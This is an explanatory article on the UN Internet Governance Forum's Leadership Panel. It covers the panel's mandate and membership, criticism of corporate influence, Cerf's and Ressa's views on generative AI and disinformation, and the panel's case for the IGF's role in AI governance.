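# The UN IGF Leadership Panel's positions on artificial intelligence governance

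## The Leadership Panel and what counts as its position

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the United Nations' annual open meeting on internet policy. Governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers attend on equal terms to discuss access, cybercrime, data protection, free expression and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the forum has also had a 15-member Leadership Panel, which advises it and promotes it externally. The UN Secretary-General appoints ten members, and the other five sit because of another office they hold. The panel's chair, Vint Cerf, and vice-chair, Maria Ressa, have both spoken publicly about AI. The wider forum also produces a lot of text on AI that readers easily mistake for the panel's.

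### A forum that adopts nothing

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that began in 2003 and ended in Tunis in 2005. At Tunis, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for policy dialogue", according to the UN press release *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. The forum first met in Athens in 2006. Its 2024 meeting in Riyadh had more than 11,000 participants, in person and online, as Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor at Aarhus, reported in CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh*. The 2026 meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December, and the IGF (2026) schedule lists 359 sessions.

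None of those sessions can produce binding decisions. The forum has no oversight role and does not help run the internet. People at the IGF can gather evidence and refer concerns, but according to BTW Media's *The first permanent IGF and the same old execution gap*, the power to decide stays with courts, public authorities, standards bodies, network operators and ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's names and addresses.

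The equal footing between participants depends on the forum not making binding decisions. A campaigner can argue with a minister as a peer because nothing either says commits the minister's government. If the forum adopted binding texts, governments would have good reason to negotiate them among themselves. A similar concern arose in December 2025 in a working group of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), the IGF body that draws up the annual programme. Some governments, particularly from developing countries, wanted a clearer way into the forum. The IGF (2025) summary of the discussion records strong support for keeping the forum "non-decision-making", and concern that a formal track for governments could change its nature.

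The IGF's legal footing, by contrast, has become firmer. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI. It recognised the IGF as the primary "multistakeholder" platform for discussing internet governance, meaning that business, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the Tunis summit, and made the IGF a permanent UN forum, but gave it no new powers. The IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) records that experts consulted by the UN asked for more policy-relevant outputs and for the forum to keep its "non-negotiating nature".

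### Why the Secretary-General added a panel

Because the IGF makes no decisions, it struggles to get noticed. Kleinwächter complained after Riyadh that the hundred pages of outcomes were confusing and that the IGF "takes place rather outside of the world news". Reformers at the UN had been working on the problem since 2018, when Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel recommended a strengthened "IGF+" the following year. In his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, Guterres proposed to make the forum "more responsive and relevant to current digital issues", in part by creating a "strategic and empowered" high-level body (paragraph 93(a)). Civil society groups quoted both phrases in a March 2021 letter to the UN, APC's *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021).

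UN officials had taken the idea to the IGF community a month earlier, at the meeting recorded in the IGF's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021). The high-level body became the Leadership Panel, and Guterres named its first ten members in August 2022 to "support and strengthen" the forum, in the words of UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022).

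### What the panel does and who sits on it

The full terms of reference are in an appendix to the IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025). They set four functions:

- giving strategic input and advice on the IGF;
- promoting the IGF and its outputs;
- supporting fundraising and the engagement of both senior figures and ordinary participants;
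- carrying IGF outputs to other bodies, and bringing those bodies' input back into the IGF's agenda-setting.

All four concern the forum itself, and none requires the panel to develop a policy on AI or any other technology. The panel can take up AI under a looser instruction to address "strategic and urgent issues" and under each member's duty to advise on emerging issues.

Members serve unpaid two-year terms and meet at least three times a year. The Secretary-General chooses them after a public call for nominations, taking regional and gender balance into account. The seats below are based on the IGF membership list as it stood in July 2026. That list shows Cerf and Ressa separately as chair and vice-chair, so their groups here are inferred from the seats left over.

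| Group | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 2 | Alkesh Kumar Sharma (India), Karoline Edtstadler (Austria) |
| Private sector | 2 | Hatem Dowidar (the telecoms group e&), Maria Fernanda Garza (Orestia; International Chamber of Commerce) |
| Technical community | 2 | Lise Fuhr (the research network GÉANT), Vint Cerf |
| Civil society | 2 | 'Gbenga Sesan (Paradigm Initiative), Maria Ressa |
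| At large | 2 | Toomas Hendrik Ilves (former president of Estonia), Lan Xue (Tsinghua University) |
| Ex officio | 5 | Three host-country representatives, the MAG chair, the Secretary-General's technology envoy |

Five of these people matter most for AI. Cerf co-designed TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on, and is vice president and Chief Internet Evangelist at Google, according to his speaker biography, APrIGF's *Vint Cerf* (2024). Ressa is a journalist who runs the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Lan Xue is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Sesan directs Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation in Nigeria. Amandeep Singh Gill holds the envoy's seat, and the transcript of the panel's public session in June 2025 gives his title as Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies (IGF, 2025).

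Under the terms of reference, the members elect a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the posts rotate annually. But Cerf and Ressa already held them at a press conference in July 2023 and still held them in June 2025, so they have been the panel's public face for most of its existence.

The MAG leads on the annual programme and the meeting itself, while the panel contributes strategic input and visibility. The choice of theme for the Nairobi meeting illustrates this division. Kenya, the host, proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Participants at a MAG meeting in June 2026 wanted the internet back in the wording, and the MAG preferred "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". The IGF (2026) summary of that meeting mentions no role for the Leadership Panel in the decision, although the theme is one of the clearest signs of how the forum frames AI.

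The panel's status in 2026 is unsettled. At a joint meeting in August 2025, the panel and the MAG noted that reappointment was the Secretary-General's decision, and Japan spoke strongly for continuing the panel, according to the published action items (IGF, 2025). The panel then argued for an extension with staggered terms in the report that the IGF posted on 30 December 2025. In April 2026, the UN's expert meeting recommended that the panel continue at least through 2026 and that later arrangements wait for the next Secretary-General. The experts also wanted a review of the panel's composition, more members from the Global South and some assurance that members take an active part.

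The panel's official membership list is out of date. It names Carol Roach as MAG chair, but the IGF's *MAG 2026 Members* (2026) lists Jennifer Chung in that post. It also gives the host-country seats to Japan, Saudi Arabia and Norway, leaving out Kenya. It still shows Cerf and Ressa as the panel's leaders. The role described in the IGF's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* is also meant to publicise the forum, but its holder is not a member of the panel.

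### Which texts speak for the panel

The panel meets under the Chatham House Rule unless it decides otherwise, so people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The public gets a summary note. The IGF (2024) note on a call of 1 November 2024 is typical. It records that the panel "agreed" to draft a two-page document, "endorsed" a timeline and "reaffirmed" its vision paper. It also lists those present, but an outsider cannot know whether anyone dissented.

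The papers and letters that the panel agreed as a body are therefore the best evidence of its positions. The IGF's page of panel records lists, under "Outputs", the vision paper *The Internet We Want* and the panel's submissions on the Global Digital Compact. A July 2025 letter on the WSIS+20 review also counts, because Cerf signed it as chair on behalf of "the full Leadership Panel and MAG". In it the IGF Leadership Panel and MAG (2025) cautioned that a small sounding board drawn from their own members could not replace broader consultation, given the diversity of views in each stakeholder group. So the panel does not claim to speak for everyone at the IGF, even in its agreed texts. The 2025 report, the latest of these texts, includes a recommendation on AI and opens with a disclaimer that the views are the panel's and not necessarily those of the UN Secretariat.

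Statements that Cerf or Ressa make on the panel's behalf carry less weight. The IGF files their opening remarks at the July 2023 press conference with the meeting summaries rather than with the outputs. Under the terms of reference, the chair prepares agendas, but nobody is designated as spokesperson, so a chair's statement is good evidence of the panel's view but not conclusive.

Members' personal remarks count least toward the panel's position. At a conference, Ressa may be speaking as a publisher, Cerf as an engineer or a Google executive, and Sesan as a campaigner, and none of them needs the other fourteen members to agree. Some texts fall between personal remarks and panel positions. For example, the panel reprinted a joint op-ed by Cerf and Gill as an appendix to its 2025 report, which suggests that the other members were comfortable with it, although only Cerf and Gill signed it.

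### The Riyadh Messages and the Policy Network on AI

After each annual meeting, the IGF Secretariat publishes "Messages", short statements that look like a list of positions. Kleinwächter counted more than a dozen on AI among the 57 from Riyadh (elsewhere in the same article he gives the total as 56). Nine appear under the heading "Governing artificial intelligence", though one of these is mostly about digital identity.

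The meeting's takeaways and calls to action do not count as Leadership Panel positions because the panel has no role in the procedure that produces them. According to the IGF, session organisers selected them at the end of their own sessions, of which there were more than 300. National and regional forums also contributed reports. The Secretariat curated a draft, published it on the last day of the meeting for community review, and then issued the final text.

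The Messages record what participants in different sessions thought, and these views sometimes conflict. One message calls "clear and unified standards" essential to AI safety, while another warns that copying international approaches without local adaptation is unsustainable. A drafting committee would have had to reconcile the two. If the Messages were panel policy, the panel would also be recommending that police and security agencies use AI against crime and terrorism, as one message on capacity building does.

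IGF Messages are easily mistaken for the panel's positions. One of the four Riyadh themes took its title from the panel's vision paper, "the Internet We Want", and promoting IGF outputs is part of the panel's job, so members may well cite a Message with approval. The experts who met in April 2026 evidently saw a wider labelling problem, as they asked the IGF to distinguish its Secretariat's work from the community's and to give clear guidance on attribution and the use of the UN emblem.

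Reports from the IGF's Policy Network on AI are also not evidence of what the panel has decided, even if they agree with it on every point. Policy Networks are year-round working groups that anyone in the IGF community can join. The MAG approves them, and for 2026 it picked four from more than 60 community proposals, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). The MAG also agreed to the appointment of the AI network's co-facilitators, Rajendra Pratap Gupta and Audace Niyonkuru.

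### The charge of corporate influence

Civil society groups opposed the panel before it existed. In March 2021 Parminder Jeet Singh of the Indian organisation IT for Change circulated *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021), an open letter to Guterres that 16 networks and organisations had initiated. More than 170 groups eventually backed it, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*. They expected the new body to run on private money, with hints of a "pay to play" model, and to become the default summit of global digital policymaking, dominated by the largest technology companies. In the letter, which Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body* reproduced, they also said the plan ran "directly counter to the outcomes" of the Tunis summit.

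That November, Singh and Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech asked Guterres to withdraw the panel, in a letter that Singh announced in *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* (2021). They argued that a leadership panel "militates against the basic idea, objectives and structure of the IGF", and asked civil society and technical groups not to nominate anyone, since nominations would legitimise it. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) was less critical. It accepted that a panel could raise the forum's profile, but feared domination by "a few powerful private and political forces" and asked for diverse members and seats for the Global South.

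Defenders replied that nobody planned to create the body the critics described. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list, in the thread *Invitation to participate in the first India IGF 2021* (2021), wrote that Guterres had listened to fears of a rival outside the IGF, and that the panel would have a "very limited mandate", similar to an executive committee for the MAG. The terms of reference largely support this. Under them, there "shall be no relationship" between membership and financial contributions. Companies get two of the ten appointed seats, the same as civil society, and the MAG keeps responsibility for the programme. The panel also did not become the top body in digital policymaking. When it met the MAG to prepare for the WSIS+20 review, the main agenda items in the IGF record were priorities for the review, the outlook for the IGF, and further work between the two bodies.

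The evidence on whether companies buy control through donations is mixed. Fundraising is one of the panel's functions, and it reported more than $500,000 from private sources in 2025, about a sixth of the $3 million a year it thinks the Secretariat needs. That is enough for donors to matter. But Kleinwächter complained that the big platforms send the IGF only "minimal" cheques, which is hard to reconcile with their buying control.

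The objection is stronger when applied to people. The safeguard counts seats by stakeholder group, and Cerf, a Google vice president, appears to hold a technical-community seat, so the count of two business members excludes the panel's chair. His standing as an engineer is enough to justify the seat, and nothing in the panel's published records shows him using the chair for his employer. Still, Google builds and sells AI models, and the rule separating membership from donations does not address that conflict of interest. The conflict is a good reason to look for the panel's agreement before treating Cerf's statements on AI as the panel's view.

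## What the panel and its leaders said about generative AI, disinformation and rights

Cerf and Ressa both spoke at length about AI at the IGF meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Ressa described it as the newest tool of an industry that profits from lies. Cerf described it as software whose danger depends on what people use it for. The panel also presented its vision paper, *The Internet We Want*, in Kyoto, and the finished version mentions AI by name in one sentence.

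### The Kyoto AI session

Ressa's keynote and Cerf's answers came in a session on 9 October that Japan, the host, had convened in support of its G7 work on AI. Japan chaired the G7 that year and led the Hiroshima AI process, in which the G7 was drafting guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the audience that the process would use the IGF to collect views from outside the G7, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023). The moderator then went through questions about the draft. Later that day Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced a public consultation on the principles, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Statements from Stakeholders* (2023).

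Cerf was advising the G7 on a draft. The moderator introduced him as the chair of the Leadership Panel, but this was not a Leadership Panel session. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was there to speak for Google, but Cerf still took one of his main examples from the company's data centres.

### Ressa: a business model that rewards lies

Ressa began with social media, which she called people's first contact with AI. Platforms use machine learning to choose what each user sees, and they earn money by holding attention. She said this design appeals to fast, emotional thinking and bypasses slower, rational thinking. According to Ressa, Rappler's data showed that lies spread even faster when they came with fear, anger or hate, and authoritarian leaders had learned to exploit this. She argued that truth depends on facts and trust depends on truth, and that a society that has lost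 all three cannot hold a fair election. She warned that 2024 would be a critical year for elections.

A day earlier, at a session on disinformation, she had said that social media exploited anger and fear, and that generative AI chatbots would exploit loneliness. She described someone turning at two in the morning to a chatbot advertised by its makers as a better friend than any human, and said that suicides and lawsuits had already followed. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Evolving Trends in Mis- & Dis-Information* (2023), she also said that she was no Luddite and that Rappler had a team in San Francisco working with OpenAI.

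Ressa's keynote called for an end to surveillance for profit, an end to bias in code, and support for journalism "as an antidote to tyranny". These three demands are the headings of a ten-point action plan that she presented in 2022 with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov, who shared the 2021 peace prize with her. She told the Kyoto audience that more than 300 Nobel laureates and civil society groups were involved. The plan asks governments, for example, to make technology companies publish independent human rights assessments, and asks the EU to ban advertising based on surveillance.

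Ressa wanted governments to act on product design before harm occurs. At a town hall on human rights, she compared content moderation to scooping a glass of water from a polluted river, cleaning it and pouring it back. She said drug companies may not test vaccines on the public to see who dies, yet technology companies release products in much the same way (Internet Governance Forum, *AI, Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, 2023). She wanted legal liability for harm, and real-time platform data for journalists and civil society as well as academics. She dismissed voluntary commitments, which she said had failed between 2016 and 2018. She said the platforms' usual response was to "deny, deflect and delay" (ABU, *Nobel Peace Prize laureate calls for action to curb disinformation*, 2023).

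In Kyoto, Jourová, who was herself regulating the platforms, warned that the cure must not be worse than the disease, because people in power could start calling uncomfortable opinions disinformation. Ressa answered that anyone may say anything on a platform and the real problem is "freedom of reach", a phrase she took from the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. Her answer works well for a rule that changes how a platform ranks every post, but less well if an official has to decide which posts lose their audience, because the official is then judging content again.

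Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended moderation. He said that only one or two in every 10,000 pieces of content viewed on Facebook were hate speech, and that AI had cut the figure by about 60% in 18 to 24 months. If that is right, moderation achieves more than Ressa allowed. But Clegg's figures covered hate speech, so they would not include a calm, plausible lie about a candidate.

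### Do lies spread six times faster?

Ressa told the Kyoto audience that, according to a 2018 MIT study, lies spread six times faster than facts on social media. The study, *The spread of true and false news online*, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, traced how rumours that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. It covered about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from a single original post, spread by about 3 million people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted.

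Ressa's number is therefore a fair summary of one measure on one platform, for claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine. It does not describe social media as a whole, and she said it had probably changed since 2018.

The study gives much less support to her claim about the cause. Vosoughi and his colleagues removed the automated accounts they could detect and found that falsehood still travelled faster, so they attributed the gap mainly to people. False stories were more novel and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not test whether Twitter's ranking of posts affected the spread, and most of the period they studied came before Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016. People may simply like sharing surprising things, in which case a platform without advertising would have some of the same trouble.

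Later research has complicated both halves of the claim. In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the MIT data and found that almost all the reported differences in how true and false stories spread disappeared when they compared cascades of equal size. False stories still produced larger cascades, so they seem to be more contagious, but they don't appear to spread in a distinctive pattern. On platform design, Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did. That is better evidence for Ressa's argument about anger than the MIT study, although Milli's team did not measure falsehood.

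### Cerf: the risk depends on the use

Cerf started from his experience as a young programmer. Software does what its programmer told it to do, which is not always what the programmer wanted, and these bugs are easy to create and hard to find. He thought most of what people were saying about AI applied to software in general, and that rules should cover both. Society now relies on software, so the danger of any program, including AI, depends on what people use it for.

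When the moderator asked what developers should disclose, Cerf wanted to know where the training material came from and how the developer had applied it, so that others could judge the system's quality. He also wanted to know the conditions under which a system will misbehave. He admitted that this was getting harder, because older programs follow explicit rules while a machine learning system only has some probability of being correct. He said developers should at least share their experience of failures and warn users of the hazards.

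He praised the EU for grading applications by risk, and said medical diagnosis and health advice deserve much more scrutiny than entertainment. When the moderator asked how to monitor compliance with the G7 code, he replied that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Google had trained a system to run the cooling in a data centre, and it cut the power needed by 40% compared with manual adjustment, which is easy to check. He had no comparable measure for the quality of a chatbot's answers. He said safety should be the most important measure of success for high-risk uses.

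Cerf also warned against reading too much into correlations. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, many flat tyres occur near hospitals because parents drive too fast to the delivery room, but the correlation alone could suggest that flat tyres cause babies. He argued that machine learning systems pick up such correlations and need a causal model as well before anyone draws conclusions. He also told the audience that building the internet "doesn't necessarily mean I know anything about AI".

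Regulators can apply Cerf's approach. A hospital regulator already knows what a dangerous error looks like, and can ask for evidence about an AI system without first defining AI. But the approach is harder to apply to Ressa's main example, social media feeds. Cerf put entertainment at the low end of the scale, and a feed looks like entertainment to the person scrolling through it. Ressa argues that these feeds damaged elections while everyone treated them as a pastime. Anyone using Cerf's scheme would have to decide whether to grade a feed by what each user does with it or by its effect on a whole country, a question he didn't address in Kyoto.

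At the panel's session on 8 October, Cerf said people would still use a perfectly secure internet to send disinformation and hate speech. He added that a digital signature cannot create trust, because people learn to trust a source through experience with it. He said accountability still matters, as does knowing who the other party is. The session's captions are in the Internet Governance Forum's *Leadership Panel The Internet We Want* (2023).

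### What other members said in Kyoto

The panel held that session to present its vision paper, and AI came up only in passing. Lise Fuhr mentioned it as one of the systems that security policy has to cover. 'Gbenga Sesan wanted human rights to apply on every device, including those not yet invented. Ressa spoke mostly about trust in data flows, the part of the paper that Cerf had asked her to introduce, and was much milder than in her keynote.

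Karoline Edtstadler, then Austria's minister for the EU and constitution, said that regulation needed a human rights approach "without stopping innovation". She noted that anyone could now use AI through ChatGPT. Hiroshi Yoshida, speaking for Japan, was more worried about time, because discussion of generative AI was only beginning and the technology was moving very fast. He thought governments and others would have to cooperate within a very short period.

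Edtstadler gave more detail at the town hall, where she appeared with Ressa and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. She supported the EU's plan to sort AI by risk, since a spam filter needs little attention while other uses could harm a whole society. A former criminal judge, she accepted AI in surgery but opposed letting it decide who goes to prison.

Edtstadler also answered the complaint that regulation comes too late or drives companies away. When Austria began work in 2020 on a law against online hatred, the platforms told her they were already good at deleting it and needed no law. Austria passed one anyway, requiring them to give users a way to report attacks, and she said almost all the companies had come to accept it. This is a minister's account of her own law, but it shows that her idea of regulating without stopping innovation included imposing duties on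 companies over their objections.

### One sentence in *The Internet We Want*

The panel finished the paper in September 2024 and reprinted it in its 2025 report. It sets out five characteristics of a good internet:

- **Whole and open.** The network should stay connected and interoperable, without shutdowns or fragmentation.
- **Universal and inclusive.** People need affordable access, useful content in their own languages, and the skills to use it.
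- **Free-flowing and trustworthy.** Data should cross borders, with protection for privacy and intellectual property.
- **Safe and secure.** Countries should cooperate against cybercrime and build up their defences.
- **Rights-respecting.** Human rights apply online as they do offline.

AI appears by name only under the last of these. There the panel asked for "ethical and responsible" use of AI and similar new technologies that limits the danger to human rights. It did not define ethical use or say who should check. Two other passages mention emerging technologies in general, and one asks everyone to consider their potential risks. The panel briefly mentioned disinformation under security, as one of the things that make cyberspace hard to police. It did not include Ressa's argument about the business model or Cerf's list of things for developers to disclose.

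In Kyoto, Cerf said the paper would keep changing and asked for criticism. The final text refers to the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted almost a year after Kyoto, so the panel did revise the paper. The panel linked its vision to the compact under four of the five headings. It cited the compact's first four objectives by number but left out the fifth, which covers AI governance.

Such a short treatment of AI is defensible, because the paper is about the internet and the panel based it on years of IGF discussions, most of them held before ChatGPT. Its general rules on privacy, transparency and lawful restrictions also apply to AI systems that run online. Still, the panel was finishing the text in 2024, when AI was high on digital policy agendas, and fifteen people from governments, companies and civil society agreed on a sentence that almost nobody would oppose.

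### Riyadh, December 2024

Five members spoke for the panel at its session in Riyadh. Fuhr moderated, Sesan and Maria Fernanda Garza joined her in person, and Cerf and Hatem Dowidar took part online. Ressa did not speak there or at the opening ceremony, so no one made her case about platforms and lies at either event. She was back with the panel at its session in Norway the following June, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel* (2025).

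The members said little about AI and spent most of the hour on connectivity and the future of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Garza repeated the paper's call for ethical and responsible use of AI. Dowidar said the internet is the backbone for AI, which he thought made the IGF's work more important. Cerf predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would work together in a new layer on top of the internet, much as the web had added one. These remarks take up a few lines in the IGF's *Internet We Want* (2024).

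In the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Ceremony* (2024), António Guterres thanked the panel and then described what governments had agreed on AI in the compact. Cerf also joined a workshop on openness in AI, the Internet Governance Forum's *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024). Speaking as the panel's chair at the closing ceremony, he asked for permanent status for the IGF and for ways to measure how useful the internet is, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony* (2024).

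### AI in the panel's 2025 report

In its report to the Secretary-General at the end of 2025, the IGF Leadership Panel wrote that AI agents could let people use the internet by talking to it, which might help users who are blind, deaf or unable to read. But agents also act on their own for billions of people, and the panel listed accuracy, the origin of information, intellectual property and safety as concerns. It wanted strong digital credentials to stop people from taking unauthorised actions in another person's name, and cryptography to verify where information came from and whether anyone has altered it.

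The panel said that data has become valuable for building AI, so its owners see a chance to charge for it and have begun to limit access. As a result, it said, reliable content increasingly costs money and "truth is becoming a commodity". The panel worried most about young people, who get nearly all their information online.

This sounds like Ressa's argument, but the mechanism is different. She blamed platforms for promoting lies, while the panel described a world in which accurate information is behind a paywall and the free material is worse. Each problem could easily worsen the other. Their remedies differ more sharply. Ressa wanted to change the companies, whereas the panel put much of its emphasis on digital literacy and on training and tools for users to protect themselves. In Kyoto, Nicolas Suzor of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had warned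 against putting the burden back on people who are already marginalised, and his warning applies to a policy that relies on literacy.

In the report, the panel also cited a now outdated forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres' electricity use would double by 2026. The agency now expects it to double by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

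### An illustration: a faked video before an election

In Kyoto, Randi Michel of the White House National Security Council described a case from Slovakia. Shortly before the country's 2023 election, fake audio circulated of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote. Journalists could show that it was false, but it came out during a 48-hour media moratorium, which made it much harder to counter.

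Ressa would have wanted most of the work done months earlier, so that the platform would not rank the video higher for making people angry and outsiders with live data could see which accounts were pushing it. She argued that companies can identify and take down networks of repeat offenders at the cost of a little revenue. Afterwards, the companies would be liable for the harm. None of this guarantees a correction within two days, and Ressa complained that fact-checks hardly spread.

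Cerf would first ask whether making or distributing election videos is a high-risk use. If it is, the developer of the video tool should have tested it for safety, disclosed how it can fail and warned people about it. A record of the video's origin would help investigators, but it would not decide whether voters believe the video, since Cerf says they rely on sources they have learned to trust. The tool would have faced little scrutiny if the regulator had classed it as entertainment.

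The panel's agreed paper, *The Internet We Want*, is clearest about what a government should not do, which is shut down the internet to stop the video or pass a vague ban on online content that could catch real criticism of the candidate. Any restriction on access would have to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The panel also asked for safeguards against misuse and for societies to prepare together for online threats "especially during election times". But the paper does not specify whether the platform must label the video, slow its spread or remove it.

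## The panel's case for using the IGF in AI governance

The Leadership Panel has written much more about where people should discuss AI than about what the rules should be. From April 2023 to August 2024 it sent papers, letters and statements to the diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact, and in 2025 it did the same for the WSIS+20 review. Its main request, which hardly changed, was to use the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) before creating something new. Only a few of these texts mentioned AI.

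### An early call for agreed AI standards

The IGF Leadership Panel's *Contribution to Consultation on the Global Digital Compact*, sent in April 2023, is its most detailed agreed text on AI policy and one of its first. In it, the panel asked governments and other stakeholders to work towards "internationally agreed norms and standards" for AI. It wanted designers to reduce bias and other risks, and called transparent and explainable algorithmic systems essential for human rights. It said platforms that moderate content with AI should do so under oversight. It also made AI literacy and resources for minority languages priorities for education. *The Internet We Want*, which the panel finished 17 months later, has only one sentence on AI.

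The panel based the paper's recommendations on the Messages from the 2022 IGF in Addis Ababa. It asked the negotiators to recognise AI efforts already under way and offered the IGF as a place to follow up on and evaluate the Compact. It didn't propose that the IGF write the AI standards.

In June, the IGF Leadership Panel and Multistakeholder Advisory Group (2023) offered the negotiators a sounding board made up of members of both groups. In July, Cerf (2023) said on the panel's behalf in *Opening statement at IGF Leadership Panel press conference* that the forum should become "more output oriented". He named AI as one reason for renewed attention to the responsible use of technology.

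### The Cerf and Gill article

Vint Cerf and Amandeep Singh Gill published "A free and open internet cannot be taken for granted" in Nikkei Asia on 6 October 2023, just before the Kyoto meeting. They argued that the multistakeholder model had served the world well for three decades and kept the internet running during the pandemic, when 1.7 billion people came online for the first time.

In the text that the IGF Leadership Panel reprinted, Cerf and Gill named "the rise of powerful AI models" as one of the changes facing digital governance. As that happens, they wrote, it is vital that "internet governance objectives and actions" stay under the lead of the IGF, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. They called the "moat" around these bodies' apolitical structure a safeguard that the world must not lose.

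Cerf and Gill argued for the three bodies' role only in internet governance. They treated AI governance as a separate subject and credited Japan, as chair of the G7's Hiroshima process, with leading discussions on it. They seem to have worried that governments responding to new technology would take over the running of the internet in the process.

### From internet governance to all digital technology

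Ten days later, the panel and the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group made a broader claim in a letter to the Compact's negotiators, *The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum stands ready to accept the responsibilities* (2023). They argued that "digital cooperation" was "essentially coextensive" with internet governance. They relied on the definition of internet governance that governments adopted at Tunis in 2005, which covers the principles, rules and programmes that "shape the evolution and use of the Internet". On that reading, AI falls within the IGF's remit whenever people use it online. The letter listed "AI & Emerging Technologies" first among recent IGF themes.

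The letter also set out how the IGF could review the Compact. UN agencies would report on progress at a dedicated track of the annual meeting, which would end in a debate with the Secretary-General. National and regional initiatives (NRIs), the local forums linked to the IGF, would hold their own discussions, and a summary would go to all UN departments.

At its February 2024 meeting in Riyadh, the panel listed global cooperation on AI and "AI at scale" among issues it could put forward for that year's annual IGF meeting, along with digital identity, connectivity and sustainable consumption (IGF Leadership Panel, 2024). The published summary does not explain what "AI at scale" meant or what form the cooperation should take.

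On 1 March Cerf (2024) told the Compact's negotiators that the IGF had "truly become a Global Digital Forum". According to the IGF summary of a meeting on 11 April, panel members agreed that the Compact's first draft made an "artificial distinction" between internet governance and digital governance and left the IGF with only the former. They also thought that the draft's many new mechanisms might duplicate existing ones. Only four of the 15 members attended, along with advisers and representatives, but the panel had already exchanged views by email.

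Maria Ressa presented the panel's case on 24 April. Ressa (2024) said that, "semantic nuances aside", the IGF had discussed every issue in the Compact. She recommended using existing bodies and "evolving them as needed". She did not repeat her own demands on AI companies.

In an open letter, the IGF Leadership Panel and Multistakeholder Advisory Group argued against treating the governance of technologies that use or enable the internet in isolation from internet governance. They objected to new UN bodies and to a review of the Compact run only from New York, which they said would lose the knowledge of engineers, small businesses and grassroots groups, especially from developing countries. But they accepted that the General Assembly or another intergovernmental body would adopt the final reports and recommendations.

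In June the panel wanted the Compact to recognise the IGF's role in "all digital and emerging technologies", according to the IGF summary. By August the panel liked much of the Compact's text. A letter signed by Cerf and the MAG chair welcomed the plan for an annual discussion track but warned of "a parallel track of UN digital processes" with no link to WSIS (Internet Governance Forum, 2024). The letter does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence that the panel opposed any particular AI body.

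Three days later Cerf (2024) told the negotiators that the IGF could identify issues that need policy attention and recommend "venues in which issues may be resolved". In some cases, he said, it might also suggest how to resolve them.

Gill was in an awkward position throughout because his office was helping with the Compact, as Cerf had said in July 2023, while the panel he sat on was criticising the drafts. He did not attend the April or June meetings. In July 2024 Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other technical experts signed an open letter asking Guterres and Gill, his technology envoy, to uphold bottom-up internet governance. Their *Press Release* (2024) presents the letter as an appeal from individual experts, so it is not a panel position.

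The panel's definition fits some AI systems better than others. A chatbot that people reach through a browser is plainly a use of the internet. A diagnostic model running on a hospital's own computers and a weapon that chooses targets without an internet connection are harder cases. Even where the definition fits, it shows only that the IGF may discuss a subject, not that the forum has the expertise to test a model or the authority to restrict one.

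### The 2025 papers

After states adopted the Compact in September 2024, the panel concentrated on the IGF's future. In February 2025, according to the IGF summary, it agreed to seek permanent status for the forum, support from the regular UN budget, and outputs that matter more to decision-makers.

In its March paper on WSIS+20 priorities, the IGF Leadership Panel argued that existing bodies could follow up the Compact without new mechanisms, even on emerging technologies. States had already agreed in the Compact to set up new AI bodies. The panel was writing about follow-up, so it was not necessarily rejecting those bodies, but it didn't explain how the IGF should work with them. In their joint letter that summer, the panel and the MAG again relied on the Tunis definition and asked for a permanent IGF, but didn't mention AI.

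Members of the panel and the MAG also served on the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board for the diplomats leading the review. The board's July paper, *Reflections on the WSIS+20 Elements Paper* (2025), included AI in an expanding scope of internet governance. The board's members had heard strong support for coordinated global AI governance and growing concern about overlapping digital processes.

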